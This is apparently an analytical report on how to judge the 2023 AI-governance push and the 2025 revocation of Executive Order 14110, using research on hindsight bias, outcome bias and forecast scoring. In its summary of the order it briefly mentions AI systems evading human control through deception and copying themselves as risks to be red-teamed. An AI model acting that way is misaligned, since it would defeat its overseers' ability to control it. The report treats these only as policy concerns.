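# Judging 2023 AI governance strategy by its results and by what was known at the time

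## The 2023 move into policy work and the losses that followed

In 2023 many of the people and funders who worried about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence turned to public policy. They feared, among other things, that AI would help someone build weapons or that AI systems would escape human control. Until then most people in the field had done technical safety research. That year campaigners published open letters, the White House collected promises from AI companies, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety, and President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on AI. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation made the turn to policy look like a mistake, but whether it was one depends on who made which choices, what they got for them,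 and what they could have known at the time.

This report calls these people the strategists, though they planned less than the word suggests and nobody directed them. Some were funders, above all Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in the field. Some worked at research groups that wrote proposals for regulating advanced AI, some worked at advocacy bodies (several of them new), and some had left other careers for policy jobs. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts the field's proposals, which range from temporary or permanent pauses in AI development, through licensing and company safety practices, to new international agreements and research hubs. Its abstract describes the field as unclear about its own research programmes. Some of the effort went to the White House, some to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and some to the EU AI Act.

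Some of these plans also conflict. Someone who wants to halt large training runs and someone who drafts a testing routine for the next one can share an office and a funder, but they are pursuing different strategies. So saying "the strategy failed" is unclear without saying which plan failed and whose it was.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The public campaign began on 22 March with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. The letter, which had 31,810 signatories by the institute's running count, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. No pause followed. The letter also contained a less famous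 list of policies, which made more progress that year than the pause did: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The statement proposed no policy, which is presumably why people who disagreed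 about policy could sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he next wanted guardrails and institutions set up early, so that AI would not surprise governments as COVID-19 had.

Officials were already working on AI policy. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would most want to copy. They also promised watermarks, a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do. The White House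 attached no penalty for breaking these commitments, but it said in the same document that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. It later issued the order, but Congress did not pass a matching statute.

Most of what people now remember then happened within four days. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) counted 28 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union behind the resulting declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), these governments accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They agreed to build a shared scientific picture of the risks and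 to write policies suited to them, though national approaches might differ. That is a weak commitment on paper, but practical results accompanied it. Ministers reported in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science, and that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models.

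The United States announced its own institute on 1 November, during the summit, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's staff would develop standards for testing AI models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers environments in which to evaluate new risks. They would also help the department carry out the duties Biden had just given it in his order. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director (U.S.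 Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce had a staffed AI Safety Institute (AISI) and a safety consortium of about 280 members. Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that AISI had signed agreements with leading companies to look for dangerous flaws in the companies' models. All of this was done under a presidential direction and a departmental decision. Congress had passed no act to create the institute, and in 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

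### What Executive Order 14110 required

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the federal government. Cameron Kerry, writing for Brookings, described this one as the longest in history, at 110 pages. Much of it concerned the government's own conduct, such as how agencies should buy and use AI and protect civil rights when they do. The part that bears on catastrophic risk is much shorter and is in section 4 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

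There Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives Presidents powers over industry for national defence. The duty fell on any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance, actual or within easy reach, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The drafters gave three examples:

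- helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

The last of these had been a fairly exotic worry a year earlier, and now it was part of a federal definition.

Such a company had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, what it was training or planned to train and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how it guarded them, and the results of its red-team tests, including any on biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself.

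Nobody can tell from a model's plans how dangerous it will be, so the drafters used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set better criteria, the reports covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, which is closer to how training runs go, it would need about a month. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

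This closely resembles the tracking of capable systems and computing power that the Future of Life Institute had listed in March. The order gave the strategists something they wanted, though the resemblance does not prove that they influenced it, and officials had other advisers. The order also left a lot out. On 25 October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, had published a joint letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, but Biden's reporting rule did not require a licence. A company over the threshold had to describe its work and its test results, and nothing in the reporting section let Commerce stop a training run because the results were bad.

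The order was also limited by its form. Biden signed it on his own authority as President, without a vote in Congress, so his successor could withdraw it the same way. Undoing a statute would have required Congress to pass another one. The instruction to use the Defense Production Act for AI reports ended in January 2025, though the Act itself remained law. Just before the 2024 election, Nicol Turner Lee wrote for Brookings that the order needed legislation from Congress to protect it from partisanship.

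### How many people, how much money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best head count, though a rough one. It estimates that in 2022 about 300 people, in full-time equivalents, did technical AI safety research and about 100 did non-technical safety work. Its estimates for 2025 are about 600 and 500. By these figures, technical work doubled while non-technical work grew fivefold, rising from a quarter of the field to about 45 per cent.

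That is a real shift, but it does not measure policy work in 2023. "Non-technical" is a wider category than policy. The author built the technical count from a list of known organisations and admitted never having come across the missing ones that a reader named. Two data points three years apart also cannot show when people moved. Some of the 500 may have arrived after the order, or even after Trump revoked it.

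Spending on policy work is even harder to measure. A table in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts AI safety funding in 2024 at $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, or 57 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another private grantmaker, comes next with $13.2 million. The table does not divide the total between policy and technical research. Two lines clearly belong to the technical side, a National Science Foundation programme at $10 million and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants at $9.9 million. Without them, policy work could have received anywhere from almost nothing to $91.3 million. The table also covers 2024 rather than 2023, and its $5 million for the Future of Life Institute is a guess based on announced programmes.

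There is no good count of the money or people in American policy work compared with technical research in 2023. The claim that the field put all its resources into Washington is therefore a guess, and probably a wrong one, because in 2025 technical workers outnumbered all non-technical workers, including those outside policy.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where it is entry (ggg), the fifty-ninth of seventy-eight. He gave the same total two months later in the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The entries next to Executive Order 14110 concern vaccination rules for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraphs of *Initial Rescissions*, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate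 extremism" but does not mention AI.

The rest took longer, because agencies had spent fifteen months acting on Biden's instructions, and their guidance and agreements did not automatically end when Trump revoked the order. Trump told two of his policy directors to review everything done under the seventy-eight documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which ordered a second review, only of actions taken under Biden's AI order.

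The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025) says that repealing the 2023 order had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished its tasks by then, and that what mattered was the fate of the work already done. This seems right for tasks with a deadline, but it fits the company reports badly. Reporting was a continuing duty, and without the order Commerce no longer had an instruction to collect the reports. For someone who cared mainly about catastrophic risk, the reporting requirements were both the most valuable part of the order and the most exposed to repeal. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, counts them among the order's core provisions.

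The revocation understandably led people to think that those who had worked for the order should have known better. The order was their most visible gain in Washington, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Trump had promised to revoke it, as Frazier points out, so the revocation was no surprise. People also knew that a statute would be harder to undo.

The other seventy-seven entries complicate that step. Trump was revoking his predecessor's orders wholesale, and he might well have revoked an AI order shaped by better lobbyists too. He did have reasons specific to AI. The Cato Institute reports his complaint that the order was excessively regulatory and held back American innovation in a race with China. But the length of the list suggests that much of the risk came from the order being Biden's, whatever its contents. This excuses the strategists less than it may seem to, because if any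 Biden order was in danger from a Republican successor, a person could have known that in 2023 without knowing anything about AI.

### What counts as an error

Arguments about blame tend to go wrong when they judge a decision by what was known at a different date. An *information set* is everything a decision-maker knew or could reasonably have found out by a stated date. In June 2023, a hypothetical funder has read a pause letter and an extinction statement, and there is no executive order. On 21 July she can learn from the White House that an order is coming and that legislation is only an intention. By the first days of November 2024 she can read at Brookings that Trump plans to revoke the order if he wins. A grant she made in June 2023 may look careless given the November 2024 information set but sensible given the one she had at the time.

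A *reversal* is the revocation, repeal or gutting of a policy gain, and each use of the term needs a policy and a date. The reversal of Executive Order 14110 was complete on 20 January 2025, in the sense that the order no longer had force. AISI still existed that evening, and Trump's second order left its future open, as the Council on Foreign Relations observed. Grouping the two as "the losses" would give them the same date, although the politics of 2025 and 2026 affected them differently.

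A *strategic error* is a choice that was worse than an available alternative, given what was known at the time. The alternative might have been technical research, or work on a statute instead of an executive order, but the person choosing must have been in a position to see that it was better. A policy can collapse without any strategic error, or survive a bad decision through luck.

Judging the 2023 work this way means asking how likely the reversal of Executive Order 14110 would have seemed to a careful person before the November 2024 election, and whether the work was reasonable given those odds.

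## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and what a result can show

Anyone who judges the 2023 strategy today knows that Donald Trump won the 2024 election and revoked Executive Order 14110. That knowledge can distort the judgment in two ways, which people often confuse. *Hindsight bias* is believing that a known result was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* is rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way.

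It would be hindsight bias to say that everybody in 2023 could see that Trump would come back and revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Someone who concludes that the order's supporters chose badly because it was gone in fifteen months is showing outcome bias. Dated forecasts from 2023 could refute the first claim. They would not settle the second, because a person can grant that the odds looked good in 2023 and still hold the loss against the strategists, overlooking that good bets sometimes lose. If Kamala Harris had won, both biases would have worked in the same strategists' favor. The order would now seem to have been safe all along, and its supporters would seem shrewd.

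Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, give the example of a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation. Hindsight bias makes the death look more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias makes people think less of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon. To see how the biases are connected, they surveyed people in Britain and Germany roughly two weeks after the 2012 Olympics ended and analysed 282 responses. Respondents rated how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and whether the International Olympic Committee had made a good decision in choosing London in 2005.

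People who thought the Games were a success also thought better of the committee, with a correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. Separately, people who thought a success had been foreseeable also thought better of it. A survey like this cannot rule out that people who enjoy the Olympics approve of everything about them. Still, it suggests that correcting someone's hindsight bias would leave their outcome bias unchanged.

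### Knowing how it ended

In the classic experiments on hindsight bias, Fischhoff (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 1975, reprinted 2003) gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, along with four possible endings. One event was the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal. The students read that the Gurkas were few but brave, that the British troops suffered from heat and cold, and that their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Some students got only the passage. Others also got a sentence on how the war had ended, but Fischhoff varied that ending, so most of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, in light of the passage.

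| Ending | Average estimate by students told no ending | Average estimate by students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students rated an ending as more probable when they believed it had happened, even for the three endings that never did. Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, which gave him 24 comparisons, and the estimated probability rose in all of them. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. The rise was larger for endings that had seemed less likely beforehand.

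Fischhoff also tested whether students could set the ending aside when asked to. He told 80 other students an ending and instructed them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but the supposed ending still gained 9.2 points. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the ending, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither figure was reliably smaller than the original 10.8. A critic who says in 2026 what the strategists should have expected in 2023 is attempting the same task as those 94 students, but has known the result for much longer.

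The students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed that the British had won thought the officers' late caution important, while those who believed that the Gurkas had won thought it rather irrelevant. Something similar can happen to the record of 2023. The White House's plan to pursue bipartisan legislation could reasonably have carried some weight with readers at the time, but readers who know that nothing came of it may now pass over it. A 1962 book on Pearl Harbor by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter partly inspired Fischhoff's work. As he recalls in *Hindsight bias*, a short note on his dissertation, she showed how critics came to blame the American naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

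Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew a result and people who did not. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person who knows the result will give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 61 times in 100. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), also called the effect small. The 2004 meta-analysis found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the height of a mountain, than for real events and case histories, so its average may overstate the bias in an argument about politics. The average may also be too high because most of the studies were published, and journals prefer positive results.

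Recent attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) reran the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But an online atlas that tracks replications of Fischhoff's experiments lists two later attempts, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, as failures. The finding rests on about a hundred studies, so these two failures do not overturn it, but they are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact numbers.

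With that caution, he calculated that reporting an outcome multiplied its odds by about two on average. Someone who would have thought a revocation of Executive Order 14110 50 per cent likely in late 2023 would, after January 2025, remember having thought it about 66 per cent likely. That shift matters, but it falls well short of "everybody could see it". If people remember the revocation as a near certainty, hindsight bias of the size found in laboratories cannot be the whole explanation. Either they are exaggerating for effect, or they had good reasons in 2023 to expect it.

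Hindsight bias does harm even when nobody is looking for someone to blame. The abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the past seems to hold no surprises and the future is then full of them. People who decide that they more or less knew what was coming have no reason to change how they forecast.

### The same operation with two endings

Outcome bias is harder to isolate, because people who think less of a surgeon after a patient dies may be inferring, perhaps correctly, that he misjudged the risk. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, avoided this problem by telling people the risk. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients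 die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions, including this one, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions told them to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. The physician's choice averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of pairs, the failed version higher in 9 per cent, and both the same in the rest. Every student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which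 probably made the gap smaller.

Baron and Hershey also used gambles. A man could take \$200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of \$300, which is worth \$240 on average. Subjects could assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result, so there was nothing hidden to infer from it. On a scale from 30 to −30, they gave the man who gambled 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The man who took the sure \$200 got 15.1 if the gamble he had turned down would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. So people give credit for avoiding a loss that nobody could have foreseen. Anyone who stayed in technical safety research in 2023 and saw the policy work fail in 2025 stands to get the same kind of credit, whatever her reasons for staying were.

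In another experiment, outcome bias led people to favour the worse reasoner. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in Baron's class on decision-making whether they would let a fellow student choose which deck to draw a card from on behalf of both of them. Each would win \$20 if the card was red. An ordinary deck had 26 red cards and 26 black ones, and a mystery deck had an unknown mix. In one condition, the fellow student drew from the mystery deck, put the card back, and switched to the ordinary deck for the second draw. A red first card was evidence in favour of the mystery deck, so she should have switched only if the card was black. The student who lost both times had therefore reasoned better than the student who won both times. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 subjects became more willing to let her choose for them and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing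 and 12 less. A funder who decides after January 2025 which policy people to trust with the next grant could easily make the same mistake.

The well-known finding from the heart operation case rested on only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the case online with 692 participants and registered their main predictions and exclusion rules before collecting data. Each participant saw only one ending, which is closer to real life, where nobody can compare the world in which Trump won with one in which he lost. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the patient lived and 0.68 when he died. This 1.1-point gap was larger than the original one, perhaps because participants had no earlier rating to repeat. However, the study used only one medical story, and no group rated the decision without learning the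 outcome, so we can't tell from the results whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

In this replication, the average rating after a death was lower but still positive, somewhere between "equally good" and "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". Most participants also thought that outcomes *should* count. Only 44 said that the result definitely or probably ought not to affect the rating, and even they rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. In 1988 Baron and Hershey had asked eight of their twenty students the same question, and seven said that outcomes should not count. So the students were mostly breaking a rule they accepted, while most people in the larger sample did not accept that rule. An appeal to judge the strategists by what they knew will therefore not persuade everyone, and it needs a supporting argument.

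Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is a bet and that its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Advice has to reach people before they choose, and no one advising a funder in June 2023 could have used the results of the November 2024 election.

### What reduces the biases

Warning people about these biases does very little to reduce them. When Fischhoff told people to ignore the outcome, their estimates barely changed, and Baron and Hershey found outcome bias even in students who thought they had resisted it. In many countries the law allows judges and juries to consider only what a defendant could reasonably have known at the time, but studies still regularly find hindsight bias in their judgments.

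More active methods have had some success. In 1988 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues reported that neuropsychologists who first wrote down a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias about the correct one. For 2023, that would mean writing down how the order might have survived before estimating how likely its revocation was. But Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller, on average, in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that did not. Some methods may still work, since an average can hide a good method among several bad ones. But thinking hard about the alternatives is not enough to show that someone has corrected for hindsight.

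According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and others found in 2016 that people showed less outcome bias when the decision-maker's intentions were made clear to them before they gave a rating. A grant review could apply this by having reviewers read and grade the original case for a grant before they learn its outcome. This only works with reviewers who don't already know the outcome, and few people who could review Executive Order 14110 are still unaware of what happened to it.

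### When a loss is evidence

Someone who does not know what a decision-maker knew may be right to count the result, because a bad outcome can be evidence about reasoning that an observer cannot see. Baron and Hershey made this point in 1988. If all we know about a space shuttle is that it blew up, it is sensible to suspect that someone decided badly and to set up an inquiry. They took this further in a 1992 article, *Judgment by Outcomes: When Is It Justified?*, where they criticised other researchers for calling people biased without showing that those people had done anything wrong.

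A second legitimate use of a result is to revise expectations about later events. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two of each, putting each ball back, and then draws a fifth, which is blue. If every mix was equally likely at the start, that draw correctly raises the estimated chance of blue from 50 to 57 per cent. In the same way, Trump's revocation of one AI order is a reason to expect more revocations in future. But this evidence became available only in 2025, so it can't be counted as part of what was known in 2023.

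Bayes' rule shows how much a hidden flaw and a visible loss have to do with each other. Call a strategy flawed if it was a strategic error. Suppose an observer who has seen none of the reasoning thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a given strategy is flawed. Suppose also that flawed strategies end in a loss 70 per cent of the time and sound ones 50 per cent of the time, politics being what it is. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In 100 such cases there would be 30 flawed strategies, of which 21 lose, and 70 sound ones, of which 35 lose:

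P(flawed, given a loss) = 21 / (21 + 35) = 37.5%

A single result, good or bad, is only weak evidence of whether a strategy was sound. One loss raises the probability that it was unsound from 30 per cent to 37.5 per cent, so most strategies that lose are still sound ones that had bad luck. A win would have lowered the probability to about 20 per cent.

The psychologist Raanan Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's defense of judging by results was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because rain makes the street wet, a wet street means it rained. The objection would be fair against someone who concluded from a loss that the strategy was flawed. But Bayes' rule supports a weaker conclusion, that the loss makes a flaw somewhat more likely. In the same way, a wet street is some evidence of rain, and how much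 depends on what else makes streets wet.

How much a loss should raise the suspicion of a flawed strategy depends on the ratio of the two loss rates, here 70 to 50, or 1.4. If sound and flawed strategies lose equally often, the ratio is 1 and the suspicion stays at 30 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which flaw a critic alleges. Because Trump revoked Biden's orders wholesale, more skilful lobbying or better drafting would probably not have saved the order, so its loss is almost no evidence that the lobbying was clumsy or the drafting poor.

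If she instead says that they should never have relied on an executive order, the ratio is well above 1, since no President could have revoked a statute by signature. But she does not need the loss to make that charge. It was already clear on 30 October 2023 that Biden was signing an order and that Congress was not passing a law. The dispute is over whether a statute was really available, and people who know the order was revoked are tempted to skip it.

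Results also become weaker evidence of how well people reasoned as more of their reasoning becomes available. Someone who has read only the open letters of 2023 has to guess at the private discussions behind the grants, and may reasonably revise that guess after a loss. Someone who has the grant memos can check whether the grantmakers considered a change of President. After that, the revocation adds little to what she knows about the quality of their thinking.

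### Five losses and one election

People usually point to several losses rather than one, and a run of failures feels more damning than a single failure, as it sometimes should. On the same illustrative inputs, if five losses are independent, each multiplies the odds that the strategy was flawed by 1.4. Together they raise the odds from about 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 2.3, which raises the probability of a flaw from 30 per cent to about 70 per cent.

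Now suppose that all five gains depended on one election, whose winner would either keep them all or undo them all. The critic has then counted one loss five times, and the figure stays at 37.5 per cent. If the election had gone the other way, the strategists' supporters could likewise have counted the five surviving policies as only one success.

Counting the losses gives a critic little extra evidence unless she is very sure that they were independent. If the five gains were certainly independent, losing all of them would raise her suspicion that the strategy was unsound to 70 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance that all five depended on a shared cause, the figure is about 55 per cent, and with an even chance it is only about 41 per cent. A sound strategy would lose five independent bets only about 3 times in 100, so when all five are lost, even a small initial chance of a shared cause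 can make it the better explanation.

Some of the losses were separate. The veto of SB 1047 came in September 2024, before the presidential election, and Trump had no part in it. On the illustrative inputs, that veto and the revocation of Executive Order 14110 would together bring the figure to about 46 per cent, if one treats the people behind the bill and the order as following a single strategy. That is doubtful, since they wanted different things and were partly different people.

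If everything depended on one election, the policy losses of 2025 are weak evidence against the strategy, but depending on one election may itself have been the mistake. An investor who loses all her money on one company can still be faulted for not diversifying, even if she was unlucky only once. Finding out whether the strategists relied this heavily on one election means looking at where the money and people went in 2023 and 2024, because the number of policies that fell in 2025 is a poor guide.

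### Choices that only success can justify

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a choice was either justified or not when someone made it. The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that this is always true. His 1976 essay *Moral Luck* describes a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to live on a tropical island and paint. He cannot know beforehand whether he can become a great artist, and no adviser could tell him. Williams thought that only the paintings could justify the choice, so any justification has to come afterwards. Even then, the painter may be unable to justify it to the family he left.

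Thomas Nagel gives a political example in his reply, an essay with the same title. Someone starts a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime, knowing that success will justify him and that failure will make him responsible for a great deal of useless suffering. The strategists of 2023 may seem to have been in a similar position. They believed that AI might cause a catastrophe, and they acted during the short time when governments were listening.

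I think the comparison mostly fails.

The painter cannot estimate his own gift, but a funder in 2023 could estimate the chance that the other party would win the next presidential election. She could also spread her money over many grants, while the painter has only one life, so she could ask in advance whether the whole set was worth its cost. And she was acting on behalf of other people, with money and political goodwill that others might have used differently. Those people are entitled to a better reason at the time than "wait and see whether it works."

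Even on Williams's terms, Trump's revocation would not show that the strategists were wrong. Williams distinguished failures of the project itself from failures caused by something outside it. His painter was wrong to go to the island if he gets there and paints badly. If an injury on the way stops him from ever painting, his choice remains unjustified, but he has not learned that it was wrong. The revocation looks like the injury, because it did not test whether federal reporting rules for AI companies reduce the risk of catastrophe. A failure comparable to the bad painting would have been companies filing reports for years while officials learned nothing useful from them.

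Williams's view fits some individuals better. A researcher who gave up a promising technical career in 2023 to work in Washington may later find that how she regards the choice depends on what came of it. But how she sees her own life does not determine whether a funder should have paid her salary.

### Reviewing the process and scoring the forecasts

An organisation that wants to learn from a loss has to decide what to hold its people accountable for. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers examined this question for American intelligence analysts in two 2011 papers, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* and *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. Under process accountability, an analyst has to show that she reached her judgment soundly, for instance by considering rival explanations and stating her uncertainty. Under outcome accountability, her superiors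 judge her by whether she turned out to be right.

Outcome accountability is hard to fake, but it punishes analysts for events that nobody could have predicted. They learn to hedge or to overcorrect for the last mistake that got somebody into trouble. Tetlock and Mellers describe a game of accountability ping-pong, in which critics blame intelligence agencies for missing a real threat and later blame them for raising a false alarm. The obvious examples are the failure to foresee the attacks of September 2001 and the false alarm over Iraq's weapons. Process accountability protects analysts from bad luck, but it can become a ritual in which people fill in the approved form to support a conclusion they had already reached. This goes unnoticed because nobody checks whether the approved process produces better forecasts.

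They proposed measuring accuracy over many forecasts and using the scores to test the process. One result depends mostly on chance, but several hundred can show whether the process is any good. They also wanted agencies to separate judgments of probability from judgments of value, so that people who disagree about policy could still agree on who had forecast well.

The outcomes people care most about in AI policy are rare. US presidential elections, for example, happen every four years, so a decent sample would take most of a century to collect. But grants also involve many smaller events that come due within a year or two, such as whether a new institute hires a director by spring or an agency publishes its guidance on time. A funder can assign a probability to each of these before making the grant and score the forecast afterwards.

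Scoring starts with *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events given a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time. A single forecast can hardly ever fail this test, because one outcome can plainly refute only a claim of complete certainty. Fischhoff asks who could refute someone claiming that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s had been 7 per cent, or 98.6 per cent. Even a hundred forecasts give an imprecise test. If a perfectly calibrated person gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred independent events, the number that happen will usually be between about 61 and 79. The range is wider if the events depend on one another, as policies under one President do.

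The usual summary of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who correctly believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.25 if she says 90 per cent.

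If half of all grantees meet their targets, someone who gives every grantee a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. But it also depends on how hard the questions are, so it is risky to compare the scores of forecasters who answered different questions.

Open Philanthropy already kept records of this sort. Its staff often wrote down probabilities while investigating a grant, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee would reach a certain milestone within a year. Javier Prieto described the practice in a June 2022 post, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, and reported on about 740 forecasts that staff had scored by then. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, and their Brier score was about 0.22, a little better than always forecasting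 50 per cent.

Prieto acknowledged the weak points. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, which makes generous scoring of borderline cases more likely. The scored forecasts were not a random sample of all staff forecasts, so the unscored ones could be better or worse. The scored forecasts also covered the funder's grants in general, not only those for AI policy.

A record like this is valuable mainly because people misremember their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had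 not. Interviews in 2026 with the strategists or their critics about what they expected in 2023 would run into the same problem. A probability of revocation that someone wrote into a grant memo in 2023 would be much better evidence. But a funder can make well-calibrated forecasts about whether grantees will hire on schedule and never ask what a new President would do to the grantees' work.

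## How likely reversal looked before the 2024 election

On the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a careful strategist could have estimated the risk that it would be reversed, because nearly all the necessary information was public. The estimate requires three probabilities: that a Republican would win the November 2024 presidential election, that the order would be reversed if a Republican won, and that it would be reversed if a Democrat won.

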